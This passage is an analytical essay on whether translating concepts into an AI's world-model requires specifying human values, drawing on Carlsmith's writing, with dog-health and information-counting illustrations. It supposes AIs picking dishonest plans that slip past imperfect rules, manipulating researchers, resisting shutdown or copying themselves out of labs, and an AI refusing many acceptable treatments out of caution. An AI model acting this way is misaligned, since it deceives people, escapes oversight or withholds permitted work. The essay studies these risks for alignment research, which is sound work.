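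Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons for optimism. Philosophy needs no physical experiments, so AIs could do it quickly. Superintelligent AIs could devise ways to produce AIs that are good at it. And AIs can presumably imitate whatever allows humans to know things about philosophy. The last reason is the most relevant to Dai's worry, since imitation doesn't require anyone to understand how the original works. Speed and schemes for improvement are less reassuring if nobody can recognise the right answer, because someone has to judge whether the schemes have improved anything.

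Dai's argument is about human values as a whole, and it applies to few translations. Deciding whether a diamond is in a vault doesn't require a theory of good philosophical reasoning, though deciding whether a person has given informed consent might, if an AI wrote everything she read before she agreed.

### Checking plans and searching for them

How accurate a translation has to be also depends on what the AI does with it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) examines Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that AIs trained with current methods will have strange drives and will most want a world that people find worthless. Carlsmith accepts that if an AI optimises the long-term future extremely hard, a small error in its values could ruin everything. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as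 resist being switched off.

Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matched honesty throughout training. Honesty keeps the first AI from deceiving people to gain power. He argues that schmonesty may do the same for the second, as long as the two concepts still agree in the cases it actually meets. Two people can disagree about whether some bizarre act would be dishonest and both be trustworthy in every situation that comes up. Similarly, a program can recognise photographs of cats well enough to be useful even though its concept of a cat differs slightly from the human one.

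The comparison depends on the AI using the concept to sort actions rather than maximising it. Suppose a translation of "honest" wrongly approves one plan in a thousand. If an AI makes a plan for other reasons and then checks it, the chance of a wrong approval is about one in a thousand. The same error rate is far more dangerous if the AI generates a million plans and chooses the most profitable one that passes. About a thousand dishonest plans would pass, and the AI could easily choose one of them, because cheating is often what makes a plan profitable.

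Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with a long-term goal may look for the nearest plan that its rules don't forbid, and that its concept of lying may stop applying when its ontology changes, as the diamond maximiser's concept of carbon did. He argues that these difficulties would arise even for an AI with perfectly human concepts, which would still have to balance its goal against its rules correctly. Ontology change is an awkward example for this argument, though, because whether the old rule still applies depends on how the AI translates it.

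He points out that people have argued at length that human values are fragile, meaning that a small error makes the result worthless under extreme optimisation. He knows of no comparable argument that a small error in the rules that keep an AI under human control would lead it to seize power. This is a fair challenge, but the lack of such an argument doesn't show that the rules are robust.

### Borderline cases that matter

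In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, a January 2026 follow-up, Carlsmith suggests that the cases where a concept is hardest to extend often matter less than ordinary ones. For example, someone who values life may not know whether a self-copying pattern in a computer is alive. But the features that make the question hard also make the pattern less like the living things she cares about, so a wrong answer may matter little to her.

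That is plausible for computer patterns and less so for chimpanzees. Someone may hesitate to call a chimpanzee a person because it lacks language, yet care about persons mainly because they can suffer, which chimpanzees can too. The feature that makes a case borderline can therefore differ from the one that makes it important. Carlsmith himself notes that some political disputes, such as whether a fetus is a person, involve philosophical questions, and that answering them wrongly may do serious harm, though usually not enough to ruin the whole future.

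He thinks manipulation could be an exception. If AIs systematically manipulated people, he would count it as a permanent disaster. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but nobody has a good account of when an emotional appeal becomes manipulative. An AI that can predict how people will react to each sentence will meet unclear cases constantly. It may be unable to ask about them because they are too complicated to explain or there is no time. Explaining a case may also be manipulative if the wording decides the answer.

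Carlsmith therefore qualifies his earlier view. The AI's concepts and its way of extending them may have to be much closer to ours where only careful philosophical thought can show how a concept applies and a mistake could cause a permanent disaster. He would first build AIs that avoid dangerous acts that take little philosophy to recognise, such as killing people or copying themselves out of the laboratory. Those AIs could then help with the subtler concepts. But he admits that the concept of manipulation may have to be dealt with before then, because AIs helping with the research could already manipulate the researchers.

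### Whether either problem would solve the other

These cases show that translation can be value-laden, but not that it is values-complete. We can test that stronger claim by asking whether someone with a perfect translator could specify human values, and whether someone with a full specification of human values could translate every concept that people value.

A translator that also covered evaluative concepts would trivially complete value specification. A user might try to avoid openly evaluative words by asking for the counterpart of "what I would endorse on reflection". This phrase seems to describe how she would react under certain conditions, but she has to specify those conditions, including how long she reflects, what she reads and who argues with her. ARC's indirect normativity is one attempt to do so. Either the translator chooses the conditions, which requires value judgements,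 or the user chooses them and so supplies part of the specification herself.

Suppose instead that the translator covers only concepts such as "diamond", "alive" and "in pain". Two neighbours might apply all these words the same way, even in the strangest cases, though only one of them would give up a year of life to avoid a month of severe pain. The translator's output is the same for both, but their utility functions differ, so that output alone can't determine each neighbour's utility function. A translator of factual concepts may need a lot of information about purposes, but it doesn't need information about how people trade one valued thing against another.

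Such neighbours seem possible, at least if the words they use alike are not evaluative. A difference in what they want would probably affect how they eventually use words like "unbearable" or "worthwhile", but it is much less likely that every difference in how much they mind pain would change what they count as pain. One could also use the translator to study what the neighbours do and infer their preferences, but this requires a method for inferring values from behaviour, which is a separate problem from translation.

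In the other direction, suppose that someone has written a correct utility function over the states of the AI's world-model. It may still not show which states count as "healthy". Imagine a man who wants his dog to be healthy and at home, and for whom neither is worth anything without the other. Let h be 1 if the dog is healthy and 0 if it isn't, and let k be 1 if the dog is at home and 0 if it isn't. Then

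u = h × k

The function gives 1 to a healthy dog at home and 0 to everything else. A sick dog at home and a healthy dog that has run away both score 0, so nobody could recover "healthy" from the scores. If he cared about health and being at home separately, with u = 2h + k, the four combinations would score 0, 1, 2 and 3. One could then tell the combinations apart, but could not learn from the scores which difference is called health.

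An AI that plans for this man doesn't need the separate concept, since the scores already rank every outcome correctly, but he needs it to check the AI's plans or understand why it ranks one above another. A specification in another form might supply the concept. For instance, a simulation of the man could be used to find out whether the dog was healthy, but only because it would reproduce how he uses words as well as what he wants. If the specification were a document in English, the AI would need a translation before it could use the document.

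For factual concepts, solving one problem does not solve the other. Translation is values-complete only if the translator must also handle concepts like reflective endorsement, with all the conditions specified. This test is informal because nobody has defined the reductions precisely, but a precise definition would have to account for the counterexamples of the neighbours and the dog.

### How many answers people would have to give

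An original illustration, which comes from no published work, compares the amounts of information involved. Suppose the owner of a sick dog cares about three yes-or-no variables: whether the dog is healthy, whether it recognises her and whether she can still pay her rent. They combine into eight outcomes, which she could put in 8! = 40,320 strict orders of preference. If every order is equally likely at the start, someone who wants to learn hers needs

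log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits

or about 15 answers to well-chosen yes-or-no questions. By contrast, whether the mirror-image dog counts as healthy is one bit, if both answers are equally likely. One undecided case for each variable would cost three bits in all. If the AI never proposes a plan that leads to such a case, it costs none.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Nearly everyone would prefer a healthy dog to a sick one if nothing else changed, and the other two variables have similarly obvious preferences. Only 48 of the 40,320 orders fit these preferences, so an AI that knew them would need about 5.6 more bits instead of 15.3. But an order of preference isn't a utility function, because it leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The number of bits also rises very quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables give 1,024 outcomes, and an arbitrary order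 of them takes almost 8,800 bits, though real preferences are far more regular.

No similar formula gives the number of borderline cases. The owner's three variables might have three such cases in total, or thousands. Many would need less than one bit each. If an AI can already predict her answer with 90 per cent confidence, the answer provides about 0.47 bits on average. One principle can also settle many cases at once. If she says that a healthy dog must be able to live on ordinary food, that settles the case of the mirror-image dog and many others she has never imagined.

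The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure how hard it is to find the right one. Doctors and lawyers argued for years about whether someone is dead if their brain has died but their heart is still beating, which is a yes-or-no question. Whether a particular conversation was manipulative is also worth at most one bit. If Dai and Carlsmith are right, people may not currently be able to supply some of these bits reliably.

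Avoiding borderline cases takes no extra bits of information, but it can rule out good plans. Suppose an AI asked to make a dog healthy finds 1,000 treatment plans, 50 of which lead to borderline cases of "healthy". It can't tell exactly where the borderline lies, which may itself depend on what people value, so it refuses 200 plans to be safe, including 150 that were not borderline. This matters little to the owner if one of the remaining 800 is nearly as good as the best. But if the dog has a rare disease and every promising treatment is new, the AI may refuse all of them. The owner could then explain more of what she means by "healthy", and each answer would let the AI reconsider some of those treatments.
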